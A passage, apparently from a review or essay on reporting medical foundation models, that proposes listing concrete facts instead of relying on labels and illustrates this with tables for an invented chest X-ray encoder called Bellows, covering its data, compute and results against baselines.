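| Pretraining by the two main self-supervised methods | about 43 |
| Trained from scratch, with no borrowed weights | about 35 |

The third row is awkward for the review, which lists self-supervision among the defining criteria. The review found public code for 62 of the 86 models (72%), but the code for 21 of these has no stated licence. Neither figure is comparable with FutureTech's 48%, which concerns weights.

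### A fuller description

An author can avoid most of these problems by reporting the facts the label is supposed to summarize. A report on Bellows, an invented encoder for chest X-rays, might do so as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 400,000 X-rays of 150,000 patients at 40 hospitals in three countries; no labels |
| Starting weights | a public vision transformer trained on 14 million labelled everyday photographs |
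| Parameters | 86 million, all active |
| Training compute | 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, not counting the starting weights |
| Tasks tested | pneumonia; tuberculosis; return to hospital within 30 days |
| Adaptation | linear probe and full fine-tuning |
| Separation of data | no hospital in both pretraining and test data |
| Known fault | a probe picks the right one of ten test hospitals for 70% of images |

The compute figure comes from the usual approximation, with 196 patches per image, two altered copies of each image and 100 passes through the data:

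6 × (86 × 10⁶) × 196 × 2 × 400,000 × 100 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

In the separate table of results, a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. The gain is the better Bellows score minus the better baseline score.

| Task | Labelled images | Bellows, probe | Bellows, fine-tuned | Same network, random start | Tuned small network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 200 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.76 | +0.08 |
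| Pneumonia | 20,000 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Tuberculosis | 200 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | +0.03 |
| Tuberculosis | 20,000 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | +0.01 |
| Return to hospital | 200 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| Return to hospital | 20,000 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 | −0.01 |

A clinic with 200 labelled X-rays has a good reason to use Bellows for pneumonia, preferably with a probe, but a hospital with 20,000 has almost no reason to. Nobody should use Bellows to predict which patients will return.

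A company that keeps its parameter count secret could still publish the second table. Producing it takes 24 training runs, half of them on only 200 images, not counting repeats with different random seeds.
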